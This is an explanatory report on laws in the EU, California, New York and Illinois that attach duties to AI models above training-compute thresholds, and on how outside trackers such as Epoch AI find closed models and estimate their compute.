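# Counting closed AI models above legal training-compute thresholds

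## Which laws use a training-compute threshold, and what crossing it triggers

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. At that speed, one H100 would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need about twelve days.

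Several laws attach duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a series of US rules, two of them now dead. Outsiders have difficulty applying these thresholds to closed models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does) private, and usually its size, training data and compute too. The main commercial models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

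Lawmakers wanted a way to identify the most capable models early. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before a model exists, because it has to buy or rent the chips in advance. Models trained with more compute have also tended to score higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. A high threshold also spares small firms, which cannot pay for training runs of that size. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mention avoiding burdens on "smaller companies behind the frontier". But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better algorithms let later developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The AI Act therefore makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for amending the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

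### The EU rule: a presumption at 10^25

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many kinds of system. The definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rougher test of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the market (a "provider" in the Act) must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

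General-purpose models "with systemic risk" face heavier duties. Under Article 51(1), a model is in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The next paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, adds that a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

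The 10^25 FLOP threshold shifts the burden of proof but doesn't define which models carry systemic risk. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP can still qualify because of its capabilities, in which case its provider has the same duty to notify the Commission, while one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can in principle avoid the classification. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore only approximates the number of systemic-risk models, and it can be too high or too low even when every compute figure is right.

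The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or within two weeks after "it becomes known that it will be met", and to send the information needed to demonstrate this. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the two-week period can start early. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that, under the Commission's guidance, a notification may be due before training is complete, and therefore before the model is on the market. The Commission may then learn of a model months before anyone else outside the company.

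A provider that accepts the compute figure can still contest the label by submitting, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Orrick notes that the burden is on the provider. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the category.

The Commission may also designate a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported to it. It may designate other models on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act sets up. Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria for these decisions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces several of them, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the kinds of input and output, and the amount of training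 compute. The Commission may use a compute figure in FLOP or infer the amount from other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. Outside trackers use much the same information to estimate compute. A provider whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. It does not require the list to include the models' compute figures.

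Article 55 requires the provider of a model that crosses the threshold to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

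The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the compute threshold or the duties it triggers. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and mainly gives companies more time to comply with the Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Steptoe, it neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the threshold as under review and can still change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Such an act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more.

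### The US rules: 10^26, first federal and then state

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy. It required companies that trained models with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and their safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

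That same month, shortly before the change of administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule mostly about chips. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models with published weights were exempt, so this is the only rule in the group aimed specifically at closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.

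California was the first state to adopt the threshold, in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

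Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency reports, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use,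 by default every three months. Only large developers face the civil penalties, so a start-up that trained a model above 10^26 would have the lighter duties and, at least under that part of the law, no fine for neglecting them.

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and the law firm Cooley describes the changes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) if the source was a frontier model. The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause, and replaced the spending test for developers with California's revenue test. The final text of the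 New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

Some commentary does not reflect the amendment. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still describes New York's law as requiring more than $100 million in compute costs. The difference is substantial for anyone counting models, because a cost test would require estimating what each training run cost as well as its size.

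Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi and colleagues report that it uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test. It adds an annual audit by an independent third party, a requirement New York included in its original act but later dropped.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
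| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
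| Deadline for incident reports (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement by large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In early December 2026, California's law is the only one of the three in force, and the other two take effect within weeks. All three face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".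 The law firm Davis Polk identifies it as Executive Order 14365 and adds that its directives include possible lawsuits against states. In March 2026 the White House also urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws (displace them with federal law). California's statute provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it.

None of this had displaced the state laws by the summer. The December order had told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard, but the commission had yet to act by July, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The firm doubted that such a standard could override state law without a clear mandate from Congress. It also described a newer Trump order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models. That order has no compute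 threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. By then, the states were the only US authorities using the 10^26 threshold.

### Counting models and counting developers

The EU classifies models, while California classifies developers. In the EU, each general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP comes under the presumption separately and requires its own notification. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, any model above 10^26 FLOP, and the statute has no provision for that status to lapse. New York and Illinois use the same design as California.

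Suppose a company has three general-purpose models on the EU market, trained with 2 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the AI Act, it has three models that the law presumes to carry systemic risk. Under SB 53, it is one frontier developer with one frontier model. If an outsider's estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the company would still clearly be a frontier developer in California, because even a third of 4 × 10^26 is above SB 53's threshold. But the true figure for its smallest model could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so the EU presumption might or might not apply to it. Rough estimates can therefore settle a developer's status if one model is clearly above the threshold, but an accurate count of models requires placing every model on the correct side.

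The contrast is limited, because most of California's duties apply to individual models once a developer is covered. The developer's safety framework covers its frontier models, a transparency report is due when it deploys one, and it must report only incidents that involve them. To check whether a particular release needed a transparency report, an outsider still has to know whether that model was above 10^26. The whistleblower rules, however, protect certain employees of a frontier developer who report catastrophic dangers from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold.

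Under California's definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. Outsiders cannot observe that intent directly, and for a time the only evidence of the company's status may be an internal plan.

### What the public gets to see

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, and these laws do little to change that. In the EU, developers send the evidence to the Commission. California requires a transparency report to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also include their risk summaries. Neither set of requirements includes training compute. A developer may include the report in the model card or system card, a technical document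 that companies commonly publish with new models of any size, so the existence of such a document does not show that the model passed 10^26.

New York will come a little closer to a public register, because section 1428 of its General Business Law requires the new office in the Department of Financial Services to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The statements cover names, addresses, ownership and contacts. The list will show that a company has declared itself a large frontier developer, but not which of its models crossed the compute threshold or by how much.

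From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Among other factors, it must consider whether the definitions are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". At present they mostly are not, so anyone outside the companies and the regulators has to estimate which closed models are above 10^25 or 10^26.

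## Which computation counts, and what counts as one model

Counting models above a threshold requires one rule for which operations to add up and another for what counts as a separate model. The EU, California and the public trackers use different rules, so they can reach different totals from the same facts.

Developers build a commercial model in several stages. In pretraining, which has usually taken most of the compute, the model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Fine-tuning continues training on smaller sets of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. "Post-training" covers everything after pretraining. Many developers also use existing models to write some of the training data, called synthetic data.

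### What the EU adds up

Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The most detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

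The guidelines' general rule is that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The annex does not list reinforcement learning as a stage, but the rule covers it because such training changes the model's parameters. The recital refers to work done before deployment, but under the guidelines, a provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life, including after release.

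| | Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Other models | Training any weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a parent model used in distillation; training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers |
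| Research and testing | Any work that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations, red-teaming, and experiments whose only product is lessons for the staff |
| Memory | | Repeating calculations to save memory during training |

Whether a developer must count the computation used to generate synthetic data depends on whether the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations that produced all 100. A developer can leave out the operations that produced publicly accessible data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public material. A developer that publishes its synthetic data can therefore report a lower total than one that keeps the same data private.

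*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different rule from the one in the guidelines. The researchers wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the Commission says this expert work informed the guidelines. They would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the current state of that model. They would exclude the computation used to create standard datasets, which a developer can reuse to train other models. They would probably also exclude the computation used to generate a private dataset with an unrelated model, which the guidelines include. Developers would not have to track in detail any operations that together use less than 20% of the total, whereas the guidelines contain no such cut-off.

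When a "student" model is distilled from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the annex leaves the parent's training out of the student's total. The European Commission repeats this in its online Q&A about the Act, but adds that the provider must count the operations used to generate private data for the student. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stay well below 10^25 even if its parent was trained with 10^26.

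DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives a different reading, in which the compute behind the original model counts for both distilled and quantised versions. (Quantisation stores a model's weights as shorter numbers so that it takes less computing power to run.) This reading fits a quantised copy, which inherits the original's weights, but it contradicts the annex on distillation.

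### Whether to count post-training at all

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that regulators should count only pretraining compute. Compute thresholds are justified by scaling laws, the observed relationships between compute and performance, and these describe pretraining. Fine-tuning also used little compute, usually about 1% of the pretraining total and at most about 14% in any large model they knew of. Developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at other companies, so measuring every version again would be a heavy burden. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but wanted regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

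The argument that post-training is small enough to leave out has weakened since then. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, estimated that fine-tuning took only about 1% of the compute for Meta's Llama 3 405B, but that post-training took roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and learn to do so largely through reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues said they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier. At DeepSeek-R1's proportions, a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would have a total of about 1.1 × 10^25, so leaving out post-training would wrongly place it below the EU's threshold.

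Outside estimates that multiply a model's size by the amount of its pretraining data leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data. They will therefore tend to fall below the figure that the guidelines require, and the gap will grow as developers move more of their compute into these stages.

### The permitted error

Providers may use any method of estimation. The annex describes two, one based on the number of chips and how long they ran, and the other on the model's architecture and the amount of training data. Providers must give an estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document their assumptions and uncertainties. Notifications give the compute to two significant figures. With the 30% margin, a provider might report 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP when the true amount is anywhere between 1.6 × 10^25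 and 3.0 × 10^25.

The 30% margin is a standard of accuracy and does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Providers compare the estimate itself with 10^25, so a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 counts as below the threshold, although the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Even a provider with full access to its own records may therefore be unable to tell with certainty whether some models exceed it.

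The two methods also give different results. When Erben and colleagues compared them on the same models, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was much larger for some models. One reason is that chip records tend to capture all computation, including work that the rules exclude. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). This would cut the average difference to about 1.18 and make an implausible figure easier to spot. The Commission left the choice of method to the provider, so a provider close to the threshold could in principle choose whichever gives the lower result.

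### Number formats and the word "operations"

AI developers long trained models mainly with 16-bit numbers. Some now do much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. The annex counts operations equally whatever their floating-point precision, so an 8-bit multiplication adds as much to the total as a 16-bit one.

At peak speed, ten thousand H100 chips need about twelve days to reach 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, but only about six with 8-bit numbers. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not the number format, could misestimate the operations by up to a factor of two. An estimate from the model's size and training data avoids this problem because the number of operations does not depend on the format.

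Some chips can calculate with integers (whole numbers) as well as floating-point numbers. California's law covers "integer or floating-point operations", as President Biden's executive order did, but Article 51 of the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. Nearly all training now uses floating-point arithmetic, but this could change, and a developer that switched to integers could then argue that much of its training compute fell outside the Act. Heim and Koessler advise the EU to write simply "operations". They also wanted the EU and US to use the same terms so that their regulators could cooperate more easily.

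### California's shorter list

SB 53 explicitly counts compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so California, like the EU, does not count pretraining alone. The copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also includes "other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

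The definition does not mention synthetic data, discarded samples, merged weights or distillation, and it sets no method of calculation or margin of error. A developer could reasonably argue that generating training data comes before the "original training run", while a regulator could reply that it is a necessary step in that run. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations on private synthetic data that took another 2 × 10^25 to generate would be a frontier model only if generating the data counted as part of the run.

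### When another company modifies the model

Companies often adapt models that someone else trained. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

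Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and company B continues the training. The indicative threshold for B is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If B uses 5 × 10^24, it normally has none of a model provider's duties. If it uses 2.5 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a new model. Because A's model was already in the systemic-risk category, the law presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities, and B must notify the Commission.

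B may not know how much compute A used to train its model, since developers of closed models rarely publish the figure. If B cannot reasonably be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the cutoff for B's modification at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the modification with 5 × 10^24 would make B a provider. For other general-purpose models, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. In this example, B's cutoff is a sixth of what it would be if B knew A's figure, so B has a good reason to attempt an estimate.

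Most customers of a closed model never hold its weights, and fine-tune it through the developer's service. The Commission will decide case by case whether the customer or the original provider has modified the model, and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. The one-third rule therefore seems most relevant to models with published weights, and to companies that obtain a closed model's weights, for example by licensing them.

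The Commission expects few modifications at present to use more than a third of the original model's training compute, and some important ones may fall below that threshold. If post-training took 20% of DeepSeek-R1's budget, it used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Another company could use that much post-training to turn someone else's base model into a reasoning model and still not count as its provider under the indicative test. DLA Piper says it has seen fine-tuning quickly have a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute, and thinks a "significant change" could occur well below the threshold.

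*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, examined the more direct approach of comparing a model's capabilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after a modification. It also considered proxies such as the amount of compute and data used in the modification. Testing behaviour would catch a modification that used little compute but changed the model's behaviour substantially. However, unlike a compute rule, this approach can't be applied until someone has modified the model.

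California has no relative rule. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would itself have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26 model but only 3% for a 10^27 model, so the test would have become stricter, relative to the original, as models grew. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, which suggests that a company doing light fine-tuning on another's frontier model is not covered. It is unclear whether the original developer must update its transparency report after an unaffiliated company substantially modifies the model, according to *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter *Out of Control*.

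### Releases, families and developers

A developer may release a model, then a faster version, a reasoning version and several updates, each with its own name. The European Commission treats all of them as one model if the same provider, or someone acting for it, developed them from the same large pretraining run. The model's lifecycle starts with that run and includes every later change, even those made after the model goes on sale.

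The Commission explains this choice in its online answers. Developers constantly make small changes, and sometimes large ones, to models already on the market, and the Commission did not yet see a good way to decide which changes are big enough to produce a different model. Counting by pretraining run gives providers legal certainty in the meantime, but it makes models harder for outsiders to count. The Commission acknowledges that a release marketed as new may legally be an old model, and that finding out may require non-public details of the training process.

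What counts as one model also affects when the rules apply. Models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A version released in late 2026 can still get this grace period if it descends from a pretraining run whose first release came before the 2025 cutoff.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps the best-known public database of models and their estimated compute, follows a similar principle in its count of models above 10^25. It doesn't separately count releases built on a model already above the threshold, so variants and fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B don't add to the total. Epoch adopted this convention before the guidelines existed because it expected that the EU would not regulate fine-tunes separately unless they significantly changed the risk.

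Epoch's list is hard to reconcile with that principle for closed models. The mid-2025 version has separate rows for OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch thinks it likely that o1 and o3, both reasoning models, build on a frontier model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o, Epoch counts GPT-4o, o1 and o3 as three models where the guidelines would count one. If OpenAI did a new pretraining run for each, three is correct. OpenAI has not published enough for Epoch to tell which happened. Epoch also judges that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used less than 10^25 because they are small, which is consistent with leaving out the training of a parent model.

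Under California's SB 53, the count starts with developers. Most of the law's requirements depend on the revenue threshold as well as compute (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so listing the companies with the full duties also requires financial data. Large developers must publish frameworks that describe how they decide when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report. Because each developer sets its own test, two companies could make similar updates and reach different conclusions.

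### One family under each convention

Take a developer with four releases:

- a base model, with 7 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and another 2 × 10^24 spent generating private synthetic data
- a reasoning version of the base model, which adds 2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning
- a small distilled version, trained from scratch with 2 × 10^24 on outputs that the reasoning version used 1 × 10^24 to generate
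- an update, made by continuing the reasoning version's pretraining for another 6 × 10^24

The table gives the total for each release in units of 10^24 FLOP, so anything above 10 is over the EU's threshold. The California column includes only the stages that SB 53 names.

| Release | Pretraining only | Stages named in SB 53 | Commission's guidelines | Guidelines plus the parent's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
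| Base model | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Reasoning version | 7 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Distilled version | 2 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Update | 13 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Releases above 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under the Commission's rules, the two releases above the threshold add only one model to the EU's total, because the base model, the reasoning version and the update all come from one pretraining run. This model passes the threshold during the reasoning stage. The distilled version has its own weights and appears to be a separate model, well below the threshold. This is somewhat uncertain because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries between models, but the EU total would be one either way.

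The count would also be one under Epoch's written convention, because the update builds on a release that is already above 10^25. If Epoch gave the update its own row, as it did for several OpenAI models, the count would be two. If every figure were ten times larger, the company would be a single frontier developer in California. If synthetic data doesn't count in California, the company would not become one until it began, or at least planned, to train the update.

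The result changes again if a different company does some of the work. If an outside firm buys the base model's weights and carries out the reasoning training, its 2 × 10^24 FLOP is less than a third of the original compute, so on the indicative test it does not become a provider. The original developer's model stays at 9 × 10^24. A model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be in use, and neither company would appear to have a duty to notify the Commission. If the original developer instead makes the reasoning version and the outside firm makes the update, the firm's 6 × 10^24 is more than half of the 1.1 × 10^25 already used. The firm becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk, and the EU's total rises from one to two.

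## How trackers find closed models and estimate their compute from technical details

Epoch AI's public database listed 3,731 AI models in November 2026, with training-compute figures for 1,429 of them (38%). Outsiders counting closed models therefore have to find out that a large model exists and then work out how much compute its developer used. Epoch has published its method for both steps.

### The search

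Epoch AI started with developers when it compiled the mid-2025 version of its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Training at this scale takes thousands of chips, so Epoch reviewed all the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It checked the other developers in its database more briefly. Anthropic isn't among the seven, although five of its Claude models are on the list.

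This step can miss a developer whose access to chips isn't public knowledge, and it can't find a model that nobody has announced. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) describe an earlier Epoch search for models above 10^23 FLOP. They note that laboratories may keep large models secret, and say they don't know how many laboratories do. A company could therefore be a frontier developer under California's law for months before any public list included its model.

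Even when a company announces a product, it can be hard to tell which model the product uses. Rahman and colleagues could not tell whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT ran on an OpenAI model or a custom one. The writing service rytr definitely relied on OpenAI's models, so it added nothing to the count.

To find less well-known developers, Epoch searched the leaderboards of common tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and of Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well as the weakest of three models that Epoch treated as above 10^25: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Of the three, only Inflection-2 has a compute figure from its developer.

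Epoch used a lower cutoff on two Chinese leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena. It examined every model that scored above models known to have been trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B.

A minimum score lets in some models that are too small, because better algorithms allow later models to match GPT-4 with less compute. This is a minor problem, since Epoch can remove them when it estimates their compute. It is harder to correct for the models the search misses, which include those that nobody has tested publicly and those that used a lot of compute but performed badly. Image and video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch examined the leading services one by one. It also searched for audio, biology and game-playing models of this size and found none that had been publicly disclosed.

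Epoch's third source was the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish model weights. This search can miss large models with few downloads, and it can't find closed models. It still helps indirectly with closed models, because Epoch compares models that lack published details with models whose compute is known.

Epoch AI now updates the database using a weekly automated Google search and adds models that its staff notice. It says it should generally add a major model within two weeks of release. For the 2024 search, Rahman and colleagues also looked through results in 15 languages other than English. Chinese was among the most productive. Searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models that were new to them. Searches of the academic literature found no models that the other methods had missed.

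### Figures from the developer

When a developer reports its training compute, Epoch records that number. Otherwise, Epoch prefers to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data. If it can't, it estimates compute from the chips used and the training time. It can use a published cost in place of chip time. Epoch infers compute from test scores only when such details are scarce.

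Inflection AI, a US start-up, is one of the few developers to have published the training compute of a closed model. Its *Inflection-2* (2023) gives "~10²⁵ FLOPs" for training on 5,000 H100 chips, mainly with 8-bit numbers. Epoch lists the model at 1.0 × 10²⁵ and labels the figure "high-precision".

The main uncertainty is the rounding. A figure given only as a power of ten could represent anything from about 7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold. Inflection AI also published the figure before carrying out its planned pre-release "alignment steps", and the EU would count any training they involved.

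The hardware details don't show whether the training run reached 10^25 operations, because the company did not say how long it took. If the chips worked at 30% to 50% of their peak 8-bit speed, they would have needed between 23 and 39 days to perform that many. A run of that length is plausible, but so is one 20% shorter, which would have fallen below 10^25.

### Parameters and tokens

When a developer gives the size of a model and the amount of training data, Epoch can count the operations with a simple formula:

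C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, mainly the model's weights. D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model processes during training.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains the factor of 6. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an input and adding the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. The total is six operations per parameter for each token. If the developer trains on the same data twice, every token counts twice.

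Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case, although it isn't a closed model. Meta's model has 405 billion parameters, and *Llama 3.1*, a web page that summarises its design, gives 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. The calculation is:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Because Meta disclosed both inputs, most of the remaining error comes from the formula, which omits some work that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. In its benchmarking instructions for the same model, NVIDIA puts the work for one training sequence of 8,192 tokens at 2.17 × 10^16 operations. The formula gives 1.99 × 10^16, about 8% less. The model is at almost four times the EU's threshold, so an 8% error can't change its classification.

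For a mixture-of-experts model, Epoch counts only the active parameters in N, meaning the ones a token passes through. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Epoch leaves out the rest because they need almost no computation for that token. Meta avoided this design for Llama 3.1, so all of that model's parameters count.

Developers of closed models usually publish neither the parameter count (N) nor the dataset size (D). ByteDance's Doubao-pro is an exception, and Epoch uses both figures to estimate its training compute at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. For some other models, the parameter count is only an estimate. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* reports Epoch's figures of about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

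An error in N or D changes the compute estimate by the same proportion. If GPT-4o had 300 billion active parameters and an estimator used 200 billion, the estimate would be a third too low. The amount of data can be even less certain. Epoch says some developers disclose only that they used "trillions" of data points. That could mean two trillion or twenty trillion, which alone makes the compute estimate uncertain by a factor of ten.

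### Chips and training time

The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs. The database has the preferred measure of utilisation for only 63 of its 3,731 models, so anyone estimating compute nearly always has to assume a value.

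Epoch tried both formulas on Llama 2 70B, an earlier and unusually well-documented Meta model. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s, the generation before the H100. With a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the hardware formula gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on two trillion tokens, so the other formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The two estimates would agree at a utilisation of 43%.

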